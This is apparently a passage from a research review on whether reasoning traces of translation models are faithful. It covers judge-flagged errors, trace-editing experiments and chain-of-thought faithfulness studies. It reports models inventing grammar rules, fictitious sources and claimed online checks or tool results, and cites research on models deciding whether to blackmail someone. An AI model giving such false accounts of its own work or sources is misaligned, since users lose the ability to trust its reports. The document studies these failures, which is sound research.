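| | Valid translation | Invalid translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid reasoning** | Potentially aligned | Silent translation error |
| **Invalid reasoning** | Right answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, wrong reason |

A silent error is the worst case for someone who relies on the trace, because nothing in the trace shows that the translation is wrong. If the trace and the translation are both wrong, pointing out the error in the trace may at least help the user reject the translation. "Potentially aligned" means only that no problem has been detected in either.

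Bao and Carpuat worry that when a good translation comes with a wrong reason, users will lose trust in the translation. But users also seem likely to trust the reason because the translation is good, and then apply it elsewhere. For example, DeepSeek-R1 gave a false rule about the Chinese marker 被 alongside an acceptable translation of the sentence about the hunter. Anyone who applied that rule to the sentence about the tiger would misread it as saying that the tiger was hunting the man.

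The phrase "right answer, wrong reason" suggests that the model acted on the wrong reason. The table can't show that, because it only lists a verdict on the trace next to a verdict on the translation.

### Five votes from one judge

The procedure first splits the trace into numbered sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then receives the source, the numbered trace and the translation, and lists any errors, giving the category, the sentence number, an exact quotation and a short rationale for each. Its instructions are to be "strict but fair" and to ignore minor rephrasing and matters of style.

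Since a model's answers vary from run to run, GPT-5.2 does this five times for each trace. An error counts only if at least three runs report the same category of error in the same sentence. This removes flukes, but all five runs use the same model, so voting won't correct a mistake that GPT-5.2 makes consistently.

Matching by sentence number also affects the totals. A false equivalence that a trace repeats in four sentences may count as four errors, while a single error that the runs place in different sentences may not be counted at all.

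The rates include only errors that remain uncorrected at the end of the trace. This seems right, because reasoning models are supposed to try things out, and a trace that moves from *el banco* to *la orilla* and stays there has worked as intended.

Bao and Carpuat applied the procedure to 100 English sentences from FLORES for each of seven target languages. The models were Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, an open-weight model of the same size from the French company Mistral.

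| Target language | Qwen3-8B: translations with a flagged error | Qwen3-8B: errors per translation | Ministral-3-8B: translations with a flagged error | Ministral-3-8B: errors per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 56% | 1.40 | 60% | 2.24 |
| Chinese | 54% | 1.86 | 65% | 3.18 |
| Cantonese | 63% | 2.30 | 100% | 3.74 |
| French | 73% | 2.81 | 74% | 2.72 |
| German | 81% | 2.94 | 69% | 3.39 |
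| Japanese | 86% | 3.51 | 93% | 3.93 |
| Urdu | 97% | 6.40 | 100% | 5.68 |
| All | 72.8% | 3.03 | 80.1% | 3.55 |

Qwen3-8B's traces have about one flagged error for every 13 sentences, while Ministral-3-8B's have about one for every five or six, and one for every three in Urdu. The two models' overall rates look similar because Qwen3-8B's traces are twice as long, averaging 39 sentences, and a longer trace has more chances to contain an error.

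### Half the Spanish flags were wrong

To find out whether the flags were justified, Bao and Carpuat took 30 Spanish and 30 Urdu translations by Qwen3-8B. Three bilingual specialists per language first saw only the source and the translation, and said whether the important meaning had survived. They then saw the trace with each flagged passage highlighted, and said whether the passage contained an error and whether the translation reflected it.

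| | Urdu | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Flags examined | 189 | 58 |
| Majority confirmed an error | 176 (93.1%) | 29 (50.0%) |
| Majority found no error | 3 | 22 |
| Borderline or tied | 10 | 7 |
| Confirmed errors reflected in the translation | 41.1% | 84.0% |
| Translations with their important meaning intact | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

For Spanish, the annotators were more confident when they rejected a flag than when they confirmed one. According to their comments, GPT-5.2 sometimes flagged reasonable word choices or ambiguities that the source itself leaves open, such as whether a "garage" is a repair shop. It also flagged some sentences for breaking a grammatical rule stricter than a native speaker would expect.

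The questionnaire may also have slightly understated the judge's accuracy. Annotators had to say whether the highlighted *reasoning* contained an error. When a translation departs from its trace, the reasoning may be good, as *haciendo como si* was, and the error is in the translation. An annotator who answered the question literally would reject a correct flag. The list of error types also didn't include a mismatch with the output. The published totals don't show how many of the 22 rejected Spanish flags involved such a mismatch.

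If we accept the check's results, the Urdu rate of 97% hardly changes. With six flags per translation and 93% of them confirmed, nearly every flagged trace must contain at least one real error.

The Spanish rate of 56% is harder to correct, because a trace with one false flag may also have a genuine one. The Spanish translations in the check had about two flags each. If the false flags were scattered at random, roughly three quarters of the flagged traces would still contain a real error, and the rate would fall to about 40%. If the flags on any one trace tended to be all genuine or all false, the rate would fall to 28%. Correcting the rate properly would require the number of checked traces with at least one confirmed error, which Bao and Carpuat don't report.

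The correction sharpens the contrast between the languages. Urdu had about three times as many flags as Spanish, but six times as many confirmed errors.

Nobody checked the other five languages, or any of Ministral-3-8B's traces. If the Spanish corrections applied to every language except Urdu, Qwen3-8B's overall rate would be between 43% and 57% instead of 72.8%. That probably overcorrects for the judge's errors, because most of those languages had more flags per translation than Spanish, and so more chances for at least one to be genuine.

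All these corrections lower the rates, but the rates could also be too low. The annotators looked only at passages that GPT-5.2 had flagged, so we can't tell from their check how many errors the judge missed.

### Reflected errors in sound translations

About five in six confirmed Spanish errors appeared in the translation, yet 24 of the 30 translations were sound. The annotators accepted a translation unless it could mislead a reader about the meaning, so an error that appeared in one might be no worse than a clumsy word. Some of the errors may also have been concentrated in the other six translations.

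Third, a model can make the right decision and give a wrong reason for it. Suppose a trace says that *agua* (water) is a masculine noun and so takes the article *el*. The noun is feminine, and takes *el* only because it starts with a stressed *a*. The translation has *el agua*, which is correct, and an annotator would reasonably say that it reflects the trace. But with an adjective, the same reasoning would produce an error, giving *el agua frío* for "the cold water" instead of *el agua fría*.

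Urdu has the reverse pattern. None of the translations was sound, but annotators found that fewer than half of the confirmed errors in the trace reappeared in the output. Bao and Carpuat suggest that the model partly corrected some of these errors as it translated and turned others into different errors. The trace may also have had little influence on many of the bad translations. Annotators can't distinguish these possibilities by comparing the trace with the output.

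### Invented rules and invented usage

GPT-5.2 compares three texts, none of which is a dictionary or a grammar. If a trace includes the claim that Spanish requires an article in some position, GPT-5.2 can check it only against its own knowledge of Spanish. Some of the rules it applies are too strict, so that knowledge is flawed.

DeepSeek-R1's French trace contains several claims of this sort. One is that "continuing resolution" should stay in English because this is "standard practice for technical terms". Another is that *confronter ce problème* is the best equivalent of "confronting the issue" in French political discourse. The trace gives no source for either. The second is doubtful, since *confronter* ordinarily means to compare things or bring them face to face, and usage guides often treat *confronter un problème* as a borrowing from English and recommend *affronter*. The translation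 uses the phrase. A French reader would understand it, so the error may be small, but the appeal to French political discourse makes the word choice sound researched.

Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, came close to testing what happens when somebody asks for the evidence. They gave four models 160 English terms from the earth sciences and language technology, each in a sentence, and asked for French equivalents. The models had to classify each equivalent as main, secondary or rare, according to whether terminology databases listed it and how often it occurred in collections of French texts.

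So each label was a claim about usage, and some were wrong. One model gave *assemblage minéral* as the main equivalent of "mineral assemblage", but a search of actual texts shows that *assemblage minéralogique* is the most common. For "megathrust earthquake", the main suggestion was *séisme de mégaséquence*, but the French term is *séisme de méga-chevauchement*.

Minder and colleagues then asked the best of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to support each equivalent with a scientific publication and a sentence from it, and told it not to invent either. Most of the publications didn't exist in French. Some were invented, and others were real English works that the model had given French titles. The researchers couldn't find any of the example sentences.

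This is the best-documented case of invented justification in translation. It is alarming because the model often got the terms right, so many of its answers must have paired a correct French term with a fictitious quotation. The model's scores also fell when it had to provide sources, though the researchers caution that ordinary variation between runs could explain this.

The experiment has limits. The model was looking up terms, not explaining a finished translation, and the prompt demanded a source for every equivalent, which encourages a model to make one up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old. A current model that can search the web should do better if it runs the searches.

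The models also reported their confidence, which was only a weak guide to whether they were right. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 tended to stay confident when they missed the correct term. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported lower confidence when it was wrong, but the confidence it reported for right and wrong answers overlapped a good deal.

Results from language teaching are more encouraging. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), human reviewers examined three systems' explanations of learners' grammatical mistakes. They had to reject any explanation that stated an incorrect rule, proposed a bad correction or explained nothing. They accepted about 95%, so false rules can't have been common. However, the task was easier than explaining a translation. The models chose from 34 grammar concepts and worked with a corrected sentence, while a translation trace may contain claims about political register,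 regional usage or anything else.

Models can invent words as well as rules. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) is about Irish words that language models made up while translating. An invented word is usually easier to expose than a false rule, because it won't be in a dictionary. Refuting a false rule may take an expert, since few grammars list rules that a language doesn't have.

### Invented checks and lookups

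Traces also contain claims about what the model has done. In one translation trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Checking examples online", but the trace shows no sign of a search. This is the clearest published example in translation, but it is a single case, and nobody seems to have counted how often translation traces contain such claims.

Outside translation, researchers have counted how often models make things up. For *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that a model can answer only with a particular tool, such as a question about the current time in a named village, and then withheld the tool. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models in Bao and Carpuat's study, made up a tool or its result in 4.1% of cases with reasoning off and 5.4% with reasoning on. With only 296 requests, that is a difference of about four cases.

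The gap was much larger when the prompt offered an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Qwen3-8B then failed in 36.2% of cases without reasoning and 56.8% with it. These figures include attempts to use the irrelevant tool, so not all of the failures are inventions.

Yin and colleagues also trained an older Qwen model to use tools, with and without a requirement to reason first. When no tool was available, its failure rate rose from 34.8% before this training to 90.2% after training with reasoning, but only to 41.4% after training without it. It's unclear how far this applies to translation. Each of these requests needed a lookup, whereas a model can translate a Japanese phrase about food without consulting anything, so it has less reason to invent a search.

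Claims to have double-checked something are more ambiguous, since a model can reread its draft without any tool. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) looked at passages where models rechecked their work on problems about networks of points and lines. In most cases, fewer than 30% of these checks found an earlier error. The others weren't necessarily fake, since sometimes there may have been no error to find. But a model's statement that it has checked its work is poor evidence that the work is now correct.

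In some models, such lines may come straight from the training data. Rajaee and colleagues inserted stock sentences into their traces, including one that describes the current step as "confirming that each complex sentence accurately communicates the original message" and another that describes the last step as correcting residual errors. A model that learns from such examples may well write that it is confirming the translation whenever it reaches that point in a trace, whether or not it has checked anything.

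Claims to have followed a glossary are similar, and much easier to test. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) cites a study by Di Natale and colleagues of legal translation from Italian into South Tyrolean German, in which the best model used the required terms it was given only 64.5% of the time. A model's claim that its translation follows the client's glossary could therefore easily be false.

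### What a reader can catch without knowing the language

Someone who reads English but no Spanish could catch the misread bug, because the mistake is about the English. They could also catch the contradiction over "bank" by following the Spanish words as strings of letters. They would need only an ordinary bilingual dictionary to catch a false equivalence such as *plumilla*.

The reader can also see where the translation departs from the trace, but will raise false alarms. The model might settle on *cansado* for "tired" in the trace and then write *cansadas* in the translation, the correct form if the tired people are all women. To a reader who doesn't know Spanish, this looks the same as a translation that didn't use the word chosen in the trace.

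A user can often check claims about the process without knowing the language. They can see whether the product has a search function or a dictionary connected, look up the title of a cited article, or search the translation for a glossary term. To detect an invented rule or check a claim about what sounds natural, the same user would have to consult a speaker or a good reference grammar.

The easiest errors to catch may not do the most harm. In the Urdu check, annotators found that 44.9% of the source misinterpretations were reflected in the translation, but only 20.2% of the internal contradictions were.

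## Does correcting the reasoning change the translation?

Qwen3-8B uses *plumilla* in both its trace and its translation, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model can take a shortcut from the input to an answer that happens to match its reasoning. Testing for a causal link requires changing the trace and checking whether the translation changes.

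### Two routes to the output

Here $X$ is the source sentence, $R$ is the trace and $Y$ is the translation. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, to separate the direct effect of $X$ on $Y$ from the indirect effect through $R$ in twelve language models.

Their models answered questions. In one example, the original question $X_0$ is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and according to the trace $R_0$, the two differ. The altered question $X_1$ replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and according to its trace $R_1$, Neptune and Poseidon have similar roles. The researchers then swap the traces. $Y_{01}$ is the model's answer to the Vulcan question given the Neptune trace, $Y_{10}$ is its answer to the Neptune question given the Vulcan trace, and $Y_{00}$ is its answer to the Vulcan question given the Vulcan trace.

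$$\text{Indirect effect} = \operatorname{Avg}[\operatorname{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \operatorname{Acc}(Y_{01})]$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = \operatorname{Avg}[\operatorname{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \operatorname{Acc}(Y_{10})]$$

This works only if accuracy is measured against the right answer to the original question. If a model is given the Neptune reasoning and answers that Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, it has followed the trace, which raises the indirect effect. The direct effect rises when a model follows the question instead, answering the Neptune question correctly despite the Vulcan reasoning.

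On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0, while GPT-4 had 21.0 and 30.0. Both models are long out of date, but the reason for GPT-4's low indirect effect still matters. When the trace contained wrong steps, GPT-4 treated them as incorrect and went on to write correct ones, which the measure counted as not relying on the trace even though GPT-4 was using it.

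The equivalent in translation would be to give a model "a chick's down" with a trace written for "a chick's beak". A model that answered with *pico*, the Spanish for beak, would be relying completely on its trace, even though the translation was wrong. A large indirect effect is therefore evidence about how the model works, not about how well it translates. Translations also aren't simply right or wrong, so researchers have to measure something narrower than accuracy, such as whether a particular mistake disappears.

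### The tests of 2023

Many later experiments build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, damaged a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning on eight multiple-choice tasks in several ways. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off partway and asked for an answer. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. They also replaced the whole text with a row of dots.

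The model relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than others. The reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% on three sets of science questions. Filler text didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. This is some evidence against the same explanation for why reasoning helps newer translation models, although the model tested was older and had no training in long reasoning.

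Average scores did not fully reflect this reliance, and they may not for Qwen3's translations either. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern when comparing easier and harder problems. They altered a step in the reasoning, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. When they altered numbers, Google's Gemma 2 9B reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, but 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models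 also rely more on their reasoning in languages where they have less knowledge.

According to *CRoS* (2026), truncation tests confuse the causal role of a step with the loss of the information in it. Models rewarded in training for depending on their reasoning, as measured by truncation, wrote shorter and less informative reasoning. This confusion would be serious in translation, because cutting the end off a trace may remove the model's last draft. If the translation then changes, that shows only that the model was using the draft.

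Handwritten edits can also make reasoning look less important than it is. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which models decide whether to blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail into the trace had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects when the model itself produced them, after the researchers resampled its reasoning from that point. The handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or quickly moved on.

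In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, however, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) found that text edits can also overstate a step's role. On invented lookup puzzles, rewriting a step in the text switched Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases, while altering the network's internal activity at the same step did so in only 76.9%. Whether a text edit understates or overstates the step's role can depend on the edit and the task.

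### Six edits to a translation trace

Bao and Carpuat applied this approach to the errors that GPT-5.2 had flagged in traces from Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. For most of the edits, they put the source sentence and the edited trace into an ordinary prompt, turned off the model's thinking, and told it to use the trace and output only the translation. They then assessed whether each targeted error was resolved, though the paper barely describes how.

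They tried six edits:

- **Hedging** keeps the faulty sentence but puts "Possibly, but this should be verified against the source" in front of it.
- **Removal** deletes the sentence and leaves the rest of the trace alone.
- **Re-reasoning after removal** deletes the sentence and everything after it, then has the model continue reasoning. The prompt also includes GPT-5.2's explanation of the error.
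- **Hindsight** shows the model the reference translation and asks it to think through how to get there. The resulting trace replaces the original one.
- **Oracle-1** keeps the whole original trace and adds a note about one error.
- **Oracle-K** does the same with notes about all the targeted errors in that trace.

The main text and the appendix describe the oracle notes differently. In the main text, each note pairs a source phrase with its translation in the reference. In the appendix, the notes contain only what GPT-5.2 reported, namely the faulty passage, the relevant words of the source and the translation, and why the passage is a problem. A model that keeps a wrong word has ignored the correction if the note supplied the right word, but it may not know a better one if the note only described the problem. The appendix describes the procedure in much more detail, so its version is probably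 the one used in the experiment.

None of the six edits is the simplest correction, which would be to replace *plumilla* with *plumón* throughout the trace and change nothing else. Oracle-1 would come closest if the main text described it correctly.

The percentages below come from the counts in the appendix. "Five languages" pools German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese.

| Errors resolved | Qwen3-8B: five languages | Qwen3-8B: Urdu | Qwen3-8B: Cantonese | Ministral-3-8B: five languages | Ministral-3-8B: Urdu | Ministral-3-8B: Cantonese |
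|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 3% | 0.5% | 0% | 49% | 20% | 9% |
| Removal | 6% | 0.3% | 0% | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Re-reasoning | 53% | 0.3% | 0% | 63% | 47% | 19% |
| Oracle-1 | 29% | 0% | 2% | 70% | 32% | 7% |
| Oracle-K | 31% | 0% | 1% | 68% | 30% | 7% |
| Hindsight | 77% | 0.3% | 0% | 86% | 35% | 13% |

For Qwen3-8B, hedging and removal resolved fewer than 7% of the errors in every language. For Ministral-3-8B, they resolved between 41% and 61% in each of the five pooled languages.

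The experiment covers only 1,208 of about 2,100 flagged errors for Qwen3-8B and 1,031 of about 2,500 for Ministral-3-8B. The procedure skips three of the edits when it can't locate the faulty sentence, but the totals for the other edits are just as low, so something else must have excluded most of the missing errors.

### A single line or the whole trace

Bao and Carpuat read these results as "suggesting limited reasoning faithfulness for machine translation". The evidence for this is fairly good for single sentences in Qwen3-8B's traces. After hedging, the average COMET score in German, Spanish and Cantonese changed by 0.0000, which is very unlikely unless nearly all the translations stayed exactly the same.

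Removal resolved only 5 of 82 Spanish errors, and false alarms can't explain a rate that low. Human annotators did reject many of GPT-5.2's Spanish flags, and an edit can't fix an error that isn't there. But even if half of the 82 were false alarms and all five resolved errors were real, the rate would be just 12%.

The hindsight result is evidence against the broader conclusion. With the same kind of prompt and thinking still off at the final step, replacing the whole trace resolved 77% of Qwen3-8B's errors in the five languages. If the trace had no effect on the translations, most of those errors would have remained. Losing one sentence out of about 39, however, seems to make little difference to the model's output.

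Deleting a decision from one place in the trace may not change the translation if the same decision appears elsewhere. Suppose the trace maps "down" to *plumilla* in one sentence and uses *plumilla* again in two later drafts. Deleting the first sentence leaves two copies of the word, which the model may follow very closely.

The comparison between Oracle-1 and re-reasoning suggests the same thing. If the appendix describes the notes correctly, both edits give Qwen3-8B GPT-5.2's diagnosis of the error. Oracle-1, which keeps the original trace, resolved 29% of the errors, while re-reasoning, which removes everything from the error onward, resolved 53%. The later part of the trace may have led the model to keep the mistake, but re-reasoning also lets the model think again, which could account for some of the difference.

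Hindsight isn't a fair test of correcting a trace, because it guides the model toward a professional translation. Any trace written with that reference in view will probably quote from it. The model doesn't seem to have copied the reference wholesale, since COMET compares the output with the same reference and the score would have risen sharply. Qwen3-8B's score changed by between −0.004 and +0.012 across the five languages. In Spanish, it fell slightly even though the edit resolved 82% of the errors. Many of those errors may have been harmless or not errors at all, and changing one word barely affects a COMET score.

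Bao and Carpuat's running text makes re-reasoning look worse than it should. In a passage that starts with Qwen3-8B's resolution rates, they report that COMET dropped by as much as 0.16 for Japanese, but that figure is for Ministral-3-8B. Qwen3-8B's Japanese score fell by 0.0003, and its largest drop in any language was 0.016. So Qwen3-8B could discard part of its reasoning, start again from the error and translate about as well overall. Ministral-3-8B lost at least 0.07 in every language and nearly 0.2 in Urdu, which seems too much for a few poor word choices to explain. The new reasoning may have spilled into the output, or the model may have stopped before finishing the translation.

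### The missing control

Half of Ministral-3-8B's errors disappear when a faulty sentence is deleted from its trace. This looks like much better evidence that a trace matters, but the replay also moves the trace from the thinking block into the prompt and turns thinking off. These changes could affect the translation by themselves.

The obvious control is to replay the unedited trace and count how many errors disappear. The appendix refers to a "baseline replay", so Bao and Carpuat apparently had such translations, but it gives no resolution rate for them. If the unedited replay resolved 45% of Ministral-3-8B's errors, removal would account for only about nine of its 54 points, whereas if it resolved 2%, removal would account for nearly all of them.

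Much of the improvement may come from the replay itself. Hedging, which keeps every word of the faulty sentence in the trace but prefaces it with a doubt, resolved 49% of the errors, while removing the sentence resolved 54%. If the sentence's content were causing the mistake, removal should have helped a good deal more than hedging. Another possibility is that Ministral-3-8B is just very responsive to being told to verify something. Replaying the trace unedited would help distinguish between these explanations.

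Qwen3-8B needs the control less. Its hedged replays resolved almost nothing, so the replay can't have resolved much by itself.

Replays have another problem that a control wouldn't remove, because the model reads its trace in a user's message instead of its thinking block. Training teaches a reasoning model to write in its thinking block and then translate. In a user's message, the same text is closer to notes from somebody else, and the instruction to use these notes could make the model follow them more than it normally would. Jia and Mu object to experiments that show a model the full reasoning and ask for the answer in a new turn, because the model can work out the answer again from the question. The same objection applies to the replays, since the source sentence is just above the trace.

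Having the model continue from an edited trace, as Jia and Mu do, doesn't hide the question either, but it puts the edited text where the model's own writing normally goes. Rajaee and colleagues inserted whole traces into the thinking blocks of two translating models without editing individual steps, so this is technically possible for open-weight models. Putting Bao and Carpuat's edits in the thinking block would clearly improve on both experiments.

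### One Urdu error in 399

In Urdu, hindsight raised Qwen3-8B's COMET score by 0.107, by far the model's largest gain in any language, but resolved only 1 of 399 errors. It is hard to see how both figures could be right. The original translations were so poor that annotators accepted none of the 30 they checked, and a gain this large should have come with quite a few corrected errors.

The translations might have become more fluent while every error remained or was replaced by another. That could explain a low rate, but it is unlikely to explain one in 399. Across the six edits, Qwen3-8B resolved two, one, one, one, zero and zero errors in Urdu, and no edit resolved more than three of 135 in Cantonese. Edits this different shouldn't all have almost no effect. A fault in the judging step, or in the files passed to it, seems more likely. If so, it affected the two models differently, because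 the same procedure counted up to 47% of Ministral-3-8B's Urdu errors as resolved.

Bao and Carpuat conclude that in Urdu, precisely repairing a faulty step doesn't fix the translation. The resolution counts are too suspect to support that conclusion. The COMET scores offer some independent evidence for it, since hedging and removal changed Qwen3-8B's Urdu average by less than 0.001. But those edits only cast doubt on a sentence or delete it, without replacing it with a better one.

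### Recovery in writing

The replays also prevent a reasoning model from dealing with a bad step in its usual way, by writing more. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) let the models keep writing. They collected mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine of their open-weight reasoning models had solved. They then interrupted each model's own trace at one of five points, changed it in one of seven ways and had the same model continue from there.

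Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others were random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The researchers sampled eight continuations after each change and counted the model as robust if most reached the right answer. Nearly all the models recovered almost every time, though the smallest did noticeably worse.

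The continuations here show that a model can correct an inserted mistake before answering, whereas in the inserted-mistake test of Lanham and colleagues, an unchanged answer suggests that the model ignored its reasoning. After the false mathematical fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", restated the problem correctly and gave an answer that agreed with the repaired trace. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

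Editing a reasoning trace can affect the result even when the meaning stays the same. When another model reworded the trace without changing its meaning, the reasoning models expressed less doubt and got fewer problems right. This was the most consistent drop of the seven changes. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made almost no difference, but their model wasn't trained to reason at length and wrote about four sentences per question. A translation experiment on a modern reasoning model should therefore also edit some sentences that are already correct, to measure how much the translation changes from editing alone.

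Von Recum and colleagues measured recovery only on problems that the models could already solve. In the translation experiment, by contrast, Qwen3-8B wrote *plumilla* itself and may have no better translation to recover to. Its hedged traces contain advice to verify a claim against the source, but with thinking switched off, the model has nowhere to write out that check.

### Erasing the knowledge instead of the sentence

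In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) edited the models themselves, because deleting a sentence from the trace doesn't remove what the network has learned.

They first had a model answer a multiple-choice question with and without reasoning, and kept the questions where the two answers agreed. They then picked one sentence of the reasoning and adjusted the model's weights over five rounds of training to make that sentence's content words less probable. Finally, they asked the question again without allowing any reasoning. If the answer changed, they concluded that the sentence had stated something the model used.

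An intervention like this could break the model, so the researchers also tested it on unrelated questions. On average, at least 94% of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed.

Across four small models and four sets of questions, erasing a reasoning step from the model's parameters changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions tested. In 12 of the 16 combinations, erasing a step changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the written reasoning. For Llama 3 8B on one set of science questions, the figures were 40% and 16%. Tutek and colleagues distinguish parametric faithfulness, which is whether a step matches what the model's parameters use to produce the answer, from contextual faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written step. A step can have either without the other. For example, it may correctly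 state information the model uses even though the answer doesn't depend on the step having been written.

Readers also rated how strongly each step supported the answer. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of erasing the step, so readers were poor judges of which steps mattered.

In translation, this method could test whether one bad association produced both the trace and the translation, which replays can't do. A researcher would erase "down means *plumilla*" and have the model translate without a trace. However, because the erased sentence contains the output word, training against it might suppress *plumilla* everywhere, whatever had originally led the model to choose it. The researcher would have to check that the model could still use the word correctly for a pen nib. Tutek and colleagues tested only English multiple-choice questions, and chose topics where facts are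 relatively easy to erase.

### What a failed edit can mean

If a researcher deletes the line about *plumilla* and the translation still contains the word, the line may have only commented on a choice that didn't depend on it. To test this, the researcher can replace the entire trace with something uninformative. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does this in question answering, using a single set of three dots. If the translation still contains *plumilla* after that, the model didn't need the trace to produce it.

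Alternatively, the information may have been elsewhere in the trace. We can test this by deleting every mention, but if the model can continue reasoning, it may write the line again. Macar and colleagues call this resilience and measure it by how many times they have to resample before the content stops reappearing. In their blackmail scenarios, sentences about planning were hard to remove, and removing them had large effects. A single deletion would have missed most of this. Repetition seems the most likely reason for many of the failures in Qwen3-8B's translations into the five pooled languages, because the model did much better when the edit replaced the whole trace.

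The model may also have used the line but not know a better translation. After the deletion, it could repeat the same word or choose another wrong one, such as *pluma*. If it chose *pluma*, the line did affect the translation, but the error would still count as unresolved. Researchers should therefore report how often the wording changes as well as how often it improves. They should also try adding *plumón* to the trace. If the model then uses the word but never produces it by itself, the problem was vocabulary, which deleting or hedging the line could not fix.

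## How the language of the text and of the explanation matters

A model trained on a huge amount of Spanish may produce *plumón* without relying on its trace. In a language with little training text, the model may rely mostly on the trace. A wrong line would then do more harm, but the trace would also be better evidence of where the translation came from.

Researchers have tested this idea on exam questions and school mathematics. The only translation results in this section come from Bao and Carpuat's edited traces.

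### Recalling an answer or working it out

*The Reliance Hypothesis*, an October 2026 paper by Resck and colleagues, proposes that models rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. If so, they should rely on it more in lower-resource languages, but mainly for factual questions, because a model has to work out an algebra problem in any language.

The researchers used the same 1,347 multiple-choice exam questions, with professional translations, in eight languages: English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Half the subjects, such as medicine and world religions, depend mostly on knowledge, and the other half are mathematics and formal logic.

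The proxy for resource level was the amount of text in each language in a public web collection, which has about 2.8 trillion tokens of English and only about 43,000 of Yoruba. That is too little to train a model to write Yoruba, so the models must have been trained on more from other sources. The proxy probably ranks the languages correctly, but the sizes of the gaps between them are doubtful.

The four models were small, open ones from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Cohere. They aren't reasoning models in this report's sense, and wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. The researchers then changed that text in one of four ways:

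- They kept only the first third.
- They replaced every character with a dot.
- They had another model replace one word with its opposite.
- They had another model paraphrase the first three quarters, and let the original model finish.

After each edit, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had fallen. If $z$ is the probability before the edit and $z'$ the probability after it, the main measure is

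$$\Delta \log p = \log z - \log z'$$

If the probability of an answer falls from 0.99 to 0.33, the log of the ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. A fall from 0.60 to 0.20 also gives 1.1, because the probability has dropped to a third in both cases. Subtraction would give 0.66 and 0.40, which would make the less certain answer look less dependent on the reasoning. This difference matters for low-resource languages, where models are less certain.

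On knowledge questions, the one-word mistake made 4% of answers less probable in English and 35% in Yoruba. These drops were more common in low-resource languages, but not clearly larger. On mathematics and logic, average reliance was similar across languages. More answers again changed in probability in low-resource languages, but by smaller amounts.

An answer counted as moved if $\Delta \log p$ exceeded 0.01, roughly a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98. Far fewer answers changed. In world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the mistake changed about 2% of answers in English and 10% in Yoruba.

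The comparison is more convincing when limited to questions that a model had answered in both languages. On knowledge questions, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On mathematics and logic, the counts were 73 and 40.

Cutting the reasoning to its first third gave different results. There was no clear trend on knowledge questions, and on mathematics and logic the cut had a larger effect in the high-resource languages.

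### Confidence

Low confidence seems to be the explanation. The one-word mistake affected the models more in languages where they were less confident in their answers to knowledge questions, with a correlation of −0.97 across the eight languages.

But within each language, the correlation disappeared. In Yoruba, low-confidence answers depended on their reasoning no more than high-confidence ones did. Confidence also fell at almost the same rate on both kinds of question, so it can't explain why only the knowledge questions showed the trend. A model's low confidence in a particular answer is therefore not good evidence that the answer depended on its reasoning.

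### The missing Yoruba answers

In English, 97% of the outputs contained both reasoning and an answer in the required format, but in Yoruba only 35% did. Cohere's Aya model produced such outputs for only 4% of the Yoruba questions, or about 54 across eight subjects, and the analysis gave its averages the same weight as those of the other models. Of the valid Yoruba answers, 31% were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

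Resck and colleagues checked how much this affected the result. With all four models, reliance on knowledge questions rose by 0.16 for every tenfold drop in the amount of text. When they excluded Aya and Meta's Llama, the two models with the fewest valid answers, the increase was 0.06, and the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was no longer statistically significant.

The editing model was told to change one word, but it did so in 67% of cases in English and about half in Bengali and Swahili, where it sometimes rewrote or cut the text. When the analysis included only true one-word edits, the difference between the two kinds of question was no longer significant. Replacing the text with dots doesn't require an editing model, and the difference held in 19 of 21 checks using that method.

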